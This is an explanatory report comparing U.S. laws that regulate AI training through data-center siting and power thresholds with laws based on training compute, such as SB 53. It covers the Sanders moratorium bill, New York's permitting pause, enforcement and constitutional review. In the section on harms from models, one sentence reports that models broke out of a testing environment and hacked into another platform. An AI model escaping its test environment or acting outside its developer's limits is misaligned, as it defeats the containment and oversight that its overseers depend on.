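# Regulating AI training by data-center siting or by training compute: what each kind of bill catches, how it is enforced and how it fares in court

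## The two kinds of bill and the terms they use

Legislatures that want to limit or oversee the training of artificial intelligence (AI) can regulate either the data centers that house the computers or the training run, which is the computation that produces a model. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, a category that includes high-density sites above 20 megawatts, until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, imposes disclosure and incident-reporting duties on anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

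The Sanders bill is a facility rule, a law that applies because of a data center's physical features, such as its power capacity, water use or location. SB 53 is a training-compute rule, a law that applies because of the number of operations used to train a model. A law's trigger is the measurable fact that brings a person or project under it. Both triggers here are proxies, meaning they stand in for a harm that is harder to measure. The findings at the start of the Sanders bill are mostly about job losses and the survival of humanity, which a data center's electricity use does not measure. SB 53 is about catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and it uses the count of operations to identify the models most likely to be capable of one.

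### Training and inference

Training is the process of making a model. It starts with pre-training, in which computers process an enormous amount of text, images or other data and adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The developer then improves the model with further training, such as fine-tuning on examples of a particular task. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. One answer takes far fewer operations than a training run. But a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and over time inference can take several orders of magnitude more operations than training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology.

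The same chips can generally both train AI models and run them to answer users' questions. A large data center may never train a model, and it would look much the same from outside if it did.

### Operations and operations per second

In AI, "compute" means computing power, and drafters need to distinguish two meanings of it, a total and a rate. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The speed of a chip, or of a cluster of chips working together, is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has traveled, and in that analogy FLOP/s is the car's speed.

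A chip running at an illustrative 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days, and a hundred thousand would need less than 12. Real clusters take longer because chips rarely run at their full rated speed.

The total, called a model's cumulative training compute, also depends on which computations the law counts. Published estimates often cover only the final pre-training run, but SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well.

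### Power, energy and water

A megawatt measures the rate at which a building draws electricity, and a megawatt-hour measures an amount of electricity used. A data center that draws 20 megawatts around the clock uses 480 megawatt-hours in a day and about 175,000 in a year. U.S. data centers used 176 million megawatt-hours in 2023, according to a Department of Energy study cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). A building at the Sanders bill's 20-megawatt line would therefore account for about a thousandth of the national total. Such a building is small by the standards of the largest markets. Officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, say a typical data center needs 30 to 200 megawatts, as Business News This Week reports in *Northern Virginia's Data Centre Boom Faces Power and Planning Challenges* (2026).

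Facility rules usually refer to rated capacity, the most power a facility is designed to draw, or to peak load, the most it actually draws. Both are rates, whereas training-compute rules are based on the total number of operations used in training. A developer with half as many chips can still reach 10^26 operations by running them twice as long.

Data centers use electricity for cooling and other overhead as well as computing. The Congressional Research Service estimates that computing equipment takes roughly half or more of the electricity and that cooling could take another 38 to 40 percent. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the total energy a facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A facility with no overhead would have a PUE of 1, while one that uses 100 megawatt-hours, 60 of them for computing, has a PUE of about 1.67. PUE affects how much computing a limit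 in megawatts allows. Under a 20-megawatt limit, a building with a PUE of 1.67 has 12 megawatts available for computing, and one with a PUE of 1.25 has 16, a third more.

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of liters of water a facility uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. Computers that draw 12 megawatts use 288,000 kilowatt-hours a day, so the facility needs 288,000 liters of water a day at a WUE of 1 and half that at a WUE of 0.5. California will require qualifying data centers to report both ratios under one of seven bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026).

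### Who approves a building and who oversees a training run

A company that wants to build a data center in the United States needs several approvals, most of them from local and state bodies. Zoning usually comes first. In early December 2026, the Board of Supervisors of Stafford County, Virginia, held three votes on the Potomac Creek Data Center and refused to amend the county's comprehensive plan, rezone the land from agriculture to heavy industry, or permit an electrical substation (Eastland 2026, *Stafford BOS Records First Data Center NO Vote, Denies Potomac Creek Applications*).

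New York's Executive Order 62, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in July 2026, suspends the processing of certain discretionary state environmental permits for data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more. These include wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Towns and counties can still issue their own permits, as MeriTalk SLG notes in *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. However, a project that lacks a required state permit can make little progress with only a local one.

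The building also needs utilities willing to supply it with power and water. AEP Ohio, an electric utility, refused new connection requests from very large customers from 2023 until 2025, according to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of local development pauses. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) describes a municipal utility authority that stopped offering water and sewer service to data centers. Federal agencies are involved only for particular equipment or places. For example, a nuclear reactor on the site needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a power line across federal land generally needs the consent of the agency that manages the land.

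A training run has no such chain of approvals. Until late 2023, no American public body was specifically responsible for overseeing large training runs, and a developer with enough chips can still start one without a permit. SB 53 was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and it mainly requires disclosure. A frontier developer, the law's term for a company above the compute line, must publish a report on each new model by the time of its release and must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties from those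 that do not comply.

### How each approach developed

Compute thresholds entered American policy on October 30, 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. They appealed partly for practical reasons: developers can estimate compute before a run, outsiders can check it afterward, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the European Union had adopted its own threshold in the AI Act of June 2024. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047*. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.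 He then convened a working group of academics and policy experts, according to the same committee's analysis of the successor bill, *SB 53* (2025). In the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to plan for changing the number or even the metric. Wiener's SB 53 kept the figure of 10^26, dropped the training-cost test, and used a company's revenue to decide who bears the heavier duties. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

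Facility rules grew out of local zoning disputes over noise, water, electricity bills and farmland. Bommarito found 222 moratoria, or temporary halts on development, in 30 states by April 2026. Nearly all were local, and about 207 covered data centers. Of those with a recorded date, 59 came from 2025 and 130 from the first four months of 2026. The count includes some proposals, so it overstates the number in force, but the acceleration is clear. Individual projects often prompted the halts. In Howell Township, Michigan, officials adopted a six-month moratorium after a developer proposed a $1 billion campus on more than 1,000 acres, and the developer later withdrew its rezoning request. Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August 2026 at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

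State governments followed the localities, with some hesitation. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on certain large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to the National Law Review's *People vs. Machines II* (2026). New York's legislature voted on June 4, 2026 for a one-year halt on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul had said in May that she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium," but in July she imposed one by executive order, with a threshold of 50 megawatts. It was the first statewide pause in the country. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that the trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her version to the legislature's, and that at least 15 other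 states are considering a ban or moratorium. In late November she had not yet signed or vetoed the legislature's stricter bill, and had until the end of the year to decide. The Sanders bill has poorer prospects. When he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report carried by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

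### Police power and levels of scrutiny

States regulate land and buildings under their police power, a general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. Congress has no such authority and must rely on a specific power in the Constitution, such as the power over interstate commerce. Cities and counties have only as much police power as their state gives them. About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, which lets a local government do only what the state has authorized, while home rule lets it act unless the state has forbidden the action. Virginia is a strict Dillon's Rule state, and Bommarito lists Virginia and Pennsylvania as the two states where local moratoria are unlawful. That probably explains the cautious form of the 12-month pause that Loudoun County's supervisors adopted in November 2026 (Cornfield 2026, *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building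 for 12 Months*). The supervisors put off their final votes on many projects, but developers can still apply, staff continue their reviews, and the county may make exceptions where a statutory deadline is near.

Even a law within a government's power may face a constitutional challenge, and the outcome often depends on how closely the court examines the law. Under rational basis review, the most lenient level, a court upholds a law if a reasonable legislature could have thought it served a legitimate purpose, and the challenger bears the burden of proof. Courts have shown zoning similar deference since the Supreme Court decided *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* in 1926. Intermediate scrutiny requires the government to show that the law substantially advances an important interest. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a law no broader than necessary. Courts apply these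 two stricter tests mainly when a law burdens a protected right such as free speech, which a law that makes companies publish statements is more likely to do than a law about buildings. New York Governor Hochul raised "constitutional and pragmatic challenges" in November 2026 when she vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate output, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

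## Choosing the harm the bill is meant to prevent

Legislators who propose limits on AI training cite harms from data centers and harms from the models trained in them. A facility rule fits the harms from data centers, because a data center raises electricity demand, uses water and makes noise whatever its computers are working on. A training-compute rule fits the harms from models, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous wherever it was trained. A bill that uses either rule to address the other kind of harm needs more justification. The main example is the Sanders bill, a facility rule that its sponsors defend partly on safety grounds.

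### Harms from the building and harms from the model

Public complaints are mostly about the data centers themselves. In a September 2026 Pew survey, 54 percent of Americans said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January, and half said they were mostly bad for home energy costs, according to Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions*. Roughly 45 local measures on data centers were on ballots in November, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes those votes mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure rather than opposition to AI research.

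Harms from models include misuse, in which a person uses a capable model to do damage, and loss of control, in which a model acts outside the limits its developer set. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Limits on a data center's water use or noise are not aimed at that kind of event.

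| Harm | Where it arises | What would measure it directly | Closer trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills, grid strain | The building's demand for power | Peak load, and the costs that utilities pass to households | Facility |
| Water shortage | Cooling | Liters used, by season | Facility |
| Noise and air pollution | Fans and generators | Decibels and emissions at the property line | Facility |
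| Misuse of a dangerous model | The model's abilities and who can use them | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Training compute |
| Loss of control | The model's abilities and behavior | Tests of behavior, incident records | Training compute |
| Job losses | Employers' use of finished models | Employment figures | Neither |

A facility rule can measure a local harm almost directly if the drafter picks the right quantity. Peak load in megawatts is a good measure of a building's demand on the grid. It is a rougher measure of the effect on household bills, which also depend on how regulators divide the cost of new plants and power lines, and a poor measure of water use. Two buildings whose computers draw the same power can differ by half in the water they need, so a bill about water use should be based on liters.

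Training compute is an indirect measure of risk even for the harms it suits, because a capable model does harm only if someone misuses it or its safeguards fail. Testing the model would measure the danger more directly, but a developer can do that only once the model exists.

Neither trigger is well suited to a bill meant to prevent job losses, which depend on how employers use finished models. Those models may run in any data center and may have been trained with any amount of compute.

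### The safety argument for a data-center moratorium

The moratorium's sponsors want one facility rule to deal with all of these harms. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the aim as slowing AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up." The findings in the U.S. Senate text cite AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's later *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shifts the emphasis slightly, replacing "the future of humanity" in the Senate announcement's list of things the bill would protect with "long-term economic and social stability."

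The safety argument rests on four premises:

- Developers need new data centers to train more capable models.
- A halt to construction would therefore slow AI development.
- The delay would give Congress time to write safety laws.
- The halt would also give Congress leverage, because companies could build again only once those laws had passed.

Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, calls the plan a "double-bank shot" in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. The law would regulate buildings to limit compute, and limit compute to hold back capabilities. Purser shares many of Sanders's concerns about AI but thinks this approach would fail.

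### How far a construction halt would slow training

Over several years, developers do need more buildings. Goldman Sachs expects the power demand of U.S. data centers to rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027, according to *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS. Technology companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on construction, which suggests that their existing sites are not enough.

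But a halt stops computing capacity from growing and leaves existing capacity running. A cluster of 100,000 chips that reaches SB 53's threshold in under 12 days could do so about 30 times a year without new construction. Developers could also move chips from serving customers to training, though they would lose some sales. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer who takes extinction risk seriously, argues that companies would put their money into better research on the chips they have. On that view, a year's freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only months.

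The writer based that estimate on judgment rather than a calculation, and made it before the bill's text was public. The delay might be longer than the post assumes, because the bill would also bar upgrades to existing data centers, which could stop developers from replacing old chips with faster ones. The delay would also grow with the length of the halt, since the missing capacity accumulates each year. A commenter on the post worries that companies might add computing power very quickly once the halt ended and produce dangerous systems that nobody was ready for. If so, the halt would help only to the extent that researchers used it for safety work.

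There is good evidence that opposition to data centers stops individual projects. Developers canceled at least $260 billion worth of projects in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained local opposition, according to data from the news outlet Heatmap in Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About half of that total was canceled in the third quarter. Of the projects that met a local backlash this year, about half were canceled.

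Other counts are lower. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for the third quarter, about half of Heatmap's figure. For the second quarter, the research project Data Center Watch found that local opposition had blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026). Some of the gap depends on whether delayed projects are counted along with canceled ones, and only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. A developer may also move a canceled project elsewhere, so none of these sums measures lost computing capacity, let alone lost training.

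Forecasts are consistent with the counts. Moratoria could delay as many as 45 percent of planned U.S. data centers, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis cited by Sunnucks in *Data center diaspora*. Texas matters most. Its governor, Greg Abbott, paused grid approvals for data centers of 75 megawatts or more in August 2026 and environmental permits in September, which put almost 20 percent of the national pipeline at risk of delay, according to Lacalle (2026) in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*.

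### Relocation to other states and abroad

A company that cannot build a data center in one state can try another. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, predicts in IT Brew's *Data center moratoriums are sweeping the nation* that if some states refuse data centers, other states, Canada or Mexico will get them. Stephen Moore, a former economic adviser to President Trump, argues in Hot Air's *Will Red States Become the New Silicon Valleys?* (2026) that construction goes where officials welcome it. He cites the $17 billion campus Google recently announced near Cheyenne, its first data center in Wyoming, and a one-gigawatt campus in Lowndes County, Alabama, that the cloud company Lambda will anchor. Both projects fit Mueller's prediction, but Moore does not show that either company had first been turned away elsewhere.

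A rule meant to prevent a local harm still partly succeeds if the data center moves to another state. New York's Executive Order 62 protects New York's rivers even if the building goes to Pennsylvania, although Pennsylvania's rivers may then be at risk. But if the harm comes from the model, moving the data center defeats the rule, because the developer trains the same model at the new site. A state moratorium is therefore a weak safety measure, however strictly the state enforces it.

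A federal moratorium would leave developers only foreign sites. Singapore paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022, and Purser notes in Asterisk that construction continued elsewhere in the region, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business together committing billions of dollars across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The day after the November 2026 midterm elections, in which several winning candidates had promised moratoria, Google's parent company announced a data-center project in Malaysia. Sunnucks puts it at $15 billion, and Hot Air at more than $10 billion. A project of that size takes longer than a day to plan, so the election result cannot have caused it, though years of local opposition in the United States may have contributed.

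Stanislav Kazanov of the consulting firm Innowise told Sunnucks that training centers are more likely to go abroad than systems that answer American users' requests, which have to stay near those users. If Kazanov is right, a halt would tend to push training, the activity that worries safety advocates most, out of the country. Kazanov also expects companies to try friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power supply before they go abroad. Another executive in the same report calls the trend "diversification, not an exodus."

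Building abroad can also be difficult. The research firm STL Partners estimates that public opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of data-center investment in Europe, against roughly $77 billion in the United States, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. By mid-August, residents of one Seoul district had been protesting against a data center for 172 days. President Trump said in November that he would stop American companies from building data centers abroad or put a "tremendous tax" on them. He had not yet discussed the idea with his cabinet, and only Congress can impose taxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*. If such a ban and the Sanders bill both took effect, American companies would have nowhere to build data centers.

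To address relocation, the sponsors' bill would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for large-scale training, to any country without laws comparable to the ones the bill calls on Congress to pass. The export ban makes Singapore a weaker precedent, because the United States has a good deal of control over the chips other countries buy, while Singapore had none over the chips its neighbors bought. But the comparable laws would have to protect workers and the environment as well as ensure safety. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first, so the controls would come close to a worldwide embargo. Purser objects that the United States would be using its influence over the chip supply to press domestic labor and environmental priorities on unwilling partners, when that influence could support international safety agreements. Purser adds that, in the long run, export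 controls also push other countries to develop their own chips.

### A rival that does not pause

The most common objection in Congress concerns China. PBS reported that Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag." The figures in Lacalle, a hostile op-ed, partly support this objection. China expects its data-center capacity to grow from 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 60 by 2030, and it can finish a 100-megawatt facility in under 12 months, about half the time it takes in the United States. But about 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and only about 10 percent to China.

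Supporters of a pause reply that a lead of that size leaves time for one. How much time depends on how fast China's capacity grows. Lacalle cites a Chinese ministry's report that national capacity for AI computing rose 146 percent in a year. If China started from a seventh of the American total and kept up that pace while the American total stayed fixed, it would catch up in a little over two years. It would probably take longer, because American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and the Sanders bill would tighten them. The United States could therefore halt for a year and stay ahead, but the bill sets no end date.

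The bill's findings also cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of a slowdown. Both support one only on the condition that other countries slow down too, and a halt in the United States alone does not meet that condition. The LessWrong writer draws the same conclusion and wants a treaty against superintelligence, with international monitoring of the computing power in data centers.

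### What Congress would gain

The value of extra time depends on what Congress does with it. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) quotes Sanders saying that the moratorium will "give us the time to figure out" how to make AI safe, and Purser replies by asking what exactly the plan is. Purser would rather Congress protect employees who report dangers and fund a safety institute that can require tests of advanced models.

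For the harms that come from models, Sanders, the moratorium's lead sponsor, turned to a compute trigger in a second bill, introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and a new federal agency to monitor advanced models. Until that agency is fully staffed and has issued safety rules, the bill would pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, as Heffernan notes in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026). The Associated Press also considered this bill unlikely to pass, in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, and Sanders plans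 to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The claim about leverage has some force. The moratorium bill lets construction resume only after Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly end the halt, so any company that wants to build would have a reason to support those laws. But one Congress cannot bind the next. A later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, and companies might find it cheaper to lobby for that. The LessWrong writer expects this outcome.

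The length of the list weakens the bargain further. It covers federal approval of AI products, job protection, the sharing of AI companies' wealth, electricity bills, a community veto over each site, subsidies and union labor. Lawmakers who agreed only on AI safety could not satisfy it. The Washington Examiner op-ed *We've seen the data center hysterics before* questions the sponsors' good faith, saying they helped block the federal AI legislation they now demand. That objection is weaker, because the White House's proposals of March 2026 would have overridden state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and a lawmaker can oppose those proposals and still want a stricter federal law.

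The best case for the moratorium may be political. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 85 percent of Democrats, 76 percent of independents and 55 percent of Republicans opposed new data centers in their communities. Few proposals about AI models have such a broad potential base of support. One reader of Purser's essay argued that the bill is a way to introduce people who worry about jobs or the environment to the larger risks of AI while taking their own concerns seriously. Purser and the LessWrong writer both fear that the bill could make AI safety look like a left-wing cause and so damage later bills. The LessWrong writer would most like the bill to make a pause respectable to discuss and then fail.

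Environmental groups don't need this reasoning, because a bill triggered by data-center siting fits the harms they want to prevent. More than 500 organizations have joined the call for a national moratorium, and the campaigners writing in Common Dreams object to rising power prices, dwindling water and polluted air, which come from the data centers themselves. They ask for a ban on superintelligence as a separate measure. Their opponents can still argue that a halt is too blunt a remedy, and several large technology companies have pledged to pay for the new power generation their data centers need.

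### The cost to other uses

A facility rule adopted for safety also stops buildings that pose no safety risk. AI made up only about a quarter of data-center workloads in 2025, according to Purser, and the dense, high-powered equipment that the Sanders bill uses to identify AI sites is also used in ordinary business and cloud computing. Mueller told IT Brew that a shortage of AI computing would raise its price and could leave companies without enough to defend themselves against hackers. Industry executives such as Nic Bustamante of the energy company Exowatt want targeted regulation instead of a general freeze (Bustamante, 2026, *A Data Center Moratorium Is a Moratorium on America's Future*).

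Some critics on the left agree with the industry about the effect of a moratorium. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) warns that a moratorium meant to stop the concentration of wealth would probably worsen it. For example, scarcity could let the companies that already own large data centers charge more for them.

The sponsors would say that AI can do harm outside training too. Ocasio-Cortez's case for the bill includes government surveillance and sexually explicit deepfakes, which come from the use of finished models. Existing data centers can already support both, so a halt to new ones would at most limit the growth of these harms.

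### A compute rule as a remedy for power and water complaints

A legislature could also easily create the opposite mismatch, which gets less attention. A lawmaker under pressure over electricity bills might cite a law on large training runs as proof of acting against the AI industry. Such a law would not address most of the problem, because it would not cover inference or non-AI computing.

A data center that only answers users' questions can use more electricity in a year than a training run of 10^26 operations, yet no training-compute rule applies to it. Suppose a chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second and draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the server around it. The training run then takes about 28 million chip-hours and 28,000 megawatt-hours. A 20-megawatt data center running around the clock uses about six times as much in a year. Even if the chips ran at a third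 of their rated speed, the training run would use less than half of the data center's annual electricity.

The number of operations is also a poor measure of the burden on any one town. The same run needs about 46,000 megawatt-hours in total with a PUE of 1.67, and about 35,000 with a PUE of 1.25. It uses 28 million liters of water at a WUE of 1, and half that at 0.5. The developer could also spread the work over several sites, in a wet region or a dry one, without changing the number of operations.

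The duties in existing compute laws do not help data centers' neighbors either. SB 53's disclosure and reporting rules do not lower a household's electricity bill or restore water to a dry well. A compute rule that stopped large training runs, as the second Sanders bill would, could reduce demand for new data centers. But developers could still use their existing data centers for inference, so nearby residents would still hear the cooling fans.

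## Writing a trigger based on power, water or location

A facility rule has to cover the buildings that worry the legislature without also covering every hospital or bank that keeps a room full of servers. Most recent American texts start with a threshold in megawatts. The drafter must then decide how to measure the megawatts, which buildings to count together and what to do about projects already under way, and these choices can matter as much as the threshold.

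### The definition in the Sanders bill

The Sanders Senate bill, S. 4214, halts work on any "artificial intelligence data center." A site qualifies as one if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale." It also qualifies if its maximum rated capacity or peak load is above 20 megawatts and it either uses liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

The at-scale test has no minimum size, and the bill does not define "at scale". The test covers inference as well as training, because a company that answers users' questions with a model is operating it. The vague wording prevents a developer from avoiding the bill by building at 19 megawatts, but it would also leave a university with a few hundred AI chips unsure whether the bill covered it. The test also fits new buildings poorly, because an unfinished building is not yet being used to train or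 operate a model.

The 20-megawatt test handles new construction better because an official can check it against the plans. Its rack and cooling conditions distinguish AI sites from other large data centers. A rack, the cabinet that holds servers, typically draws less than 10 kilowatts when it holds ordinary business servers, but can draw more than 100 when packed with the newest AI chips. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and at high densities moving air cannot remove the heat fast enough, so operators pipe liquid to the chips or submerge the servers in it.

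Either condition is enough, and a single rack can satisfy the first. A 25-megawatt cloud data center would qualify if it had wiring for one dense rack. If it instead used air cooling and could supply no rack with more than 15 kilowatts, it would qualify only if its operator ran AI there at scale.

### Rated capacity or actual load

Developers build in spare capacity and often fill a building over several years, so a data center rated at 30 megawatts might draw only 12 in its first year. A 20-megawatt trigger based on actual load would miss it until demand grew, after the building was already built. A trigger based on rated capacity catches it at the planning stage, but also catches a building that never fills up.

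S. 4214 applies if either figure exceeds the threshold. New York's Executive Order 62 does the same by covering data centers that "consume or can consume" 50 megawatts. The legislature's rival bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), sets its threshold at 20 megawatts of "peak demand" but does not define the term. For a proposed building, peak demand can only be a forecast, usually supplied by the developer. An earlier New York State Senate bill avoided this problem by covering sites "capable of using" 20 megawatts.

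### One building or a campus

A developer could stay below a megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into small buildings. S. 4214 therefore adds together everything on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" that one company or its affiliates own or operate. Two neighboring 15-megawatt halls, one owned by a parent company and the other by its subsidiary, count as a single 30-megawatt site. If unrelated companies own and run them, each counts separately. The rule also applies to multi-occupant buildings, so a landlord can't avoid the threshold by splitting the power among ten tenants.

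The meaning of "otherwise connected" is less certain. Developers can link distant data centers by fiber-optic cable to train one model, and a regulator might call such sites connected. A court would more likely read the phrase in line with "contiguous" and "adjacent" and require the sites to be physically close.

The two New York texts group facilities differently. The order's definition, which Mondaq (2026) quotes, groups facilities on the same or contiguous sites without mentioning who owns them. Two unrelated companies with 30 megawatts each on adjoining plots might therefore together exceed the 50-megawatt threshold. The legislature's bill requires common ownership or control, but it groups only facilities "at the same site," so a developer could argue that two adjoining parcels are two sites. S. 4214 has the most careful wording of the three on this point.

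### What S. 4214 stops and what would end the halt

Under the bill, the construction or upgrading of AI data centers could not "commence or proceed" from the day of enactment onward. The word "proceed" covers half-built projects, and the bill has no exemption that would let them continue.

The bill does not define upgrading. Replacing a failed chip with an identical one is probably maintenance, and installing a new generation of chips is probably an upgrade. Courts would have to settle the cases in between, such as replacing a worn-out cooling system with a better one. The bill may also miss conversions. A 25-megawatt building with air cooling and low-power racks is not an AI data center under the 20-megawatt test, so refitting it for AI does not clearly count as upgrading an existing one. A drafter could cover conversions by including any work that would bring a site within the definition.

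No official could waive the halt. To end it, Congress would have to pass laws that meet certain conditions, and several of these are results no statute can guarantee, such as keeping new AI data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills or harming the environment. People could argue indefinitely about whether a law met those conditions. But Congress must also state expressly that it is ending the halt, and because anyone can verify that, the statement would probably settle the matter in practice.

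The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center. It lists 11 items to report, including energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies. None of them concerns the number of chips at a site or the models trained there, which is odd given the sponsors' safety argument.

The export controls cover chips and any product that contains them, including networking equipment and data storage systems, and extend to resale within a country that lacks comparable laws. The export section uses the term "AI data center", but through a drafting slip the bill defines it only for the section on the moratorium. A court would probably apply that definition to exports too, but anyone copying the bill should move it to the front.

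Sanders introduced the bill on March 25, 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### New York's order and the legislature's bill

New York has two texts on the same subject, one in force and one waiting for the governor.

| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
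|---|---|---|
| Size | 50 megawatts or more | 20 megawatts or more |
| What it halts | Discretionary permits from the Department of Environmental Conservation | All new approvals from the same department |
| Projects it spares | Those with applications complete before July 14, 2026 | Those that start construction by the effective date; changes to existing permits and renewals |
| Exempt uses | Manufacturing, research, education, medical care | Manufacturing; research at sites that a public research institution controls |
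| End | Completion of a statewide environmental study | One year after taking effect |

An agency can refuse a discretionary permit on its own judgment, whereas it must issue other permits to anyone who meets fixed requirements. The order works through discretionary permits, so a data center that needs none can go ahead whatever its size, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The legislature's bill has a similar gap because it halts approvals from only one state department.

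The order's research exemption could be broad. As Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, the exemption covers facilities "primarily used for" research, and AI developers call much of their work research. Developers could also argue that a site that only trains its owner's models is not a data center under the order. The order defines a data center as a facility that provides data storage, cloud computing or content delivery, and such a site does none of these in the usual sense. The state could answer that training is cloud computing for "internal operations," which the definition includes. The legislature's bill is clearer on both points. It exempts a research site only if a public institution owns or controls it, and its list of covered uses begins with "computing infrastructure."

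The texts also treat unfinished projects differently. Under the order, a project's treatment depends on whether the department had deemed its application complete by a certain date, which the department's records will show. Under the bill, it depends on whether the developer has begun construction, a term the bill does not define. The Business Council of New York State's memo *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)* objects that this leaves approved but unbuilt projects in doubt. The objection is only partly right, because the bill bars new approvals rather than construction. A developer who already holds every permit could still build, but one who still needs a permit could not.

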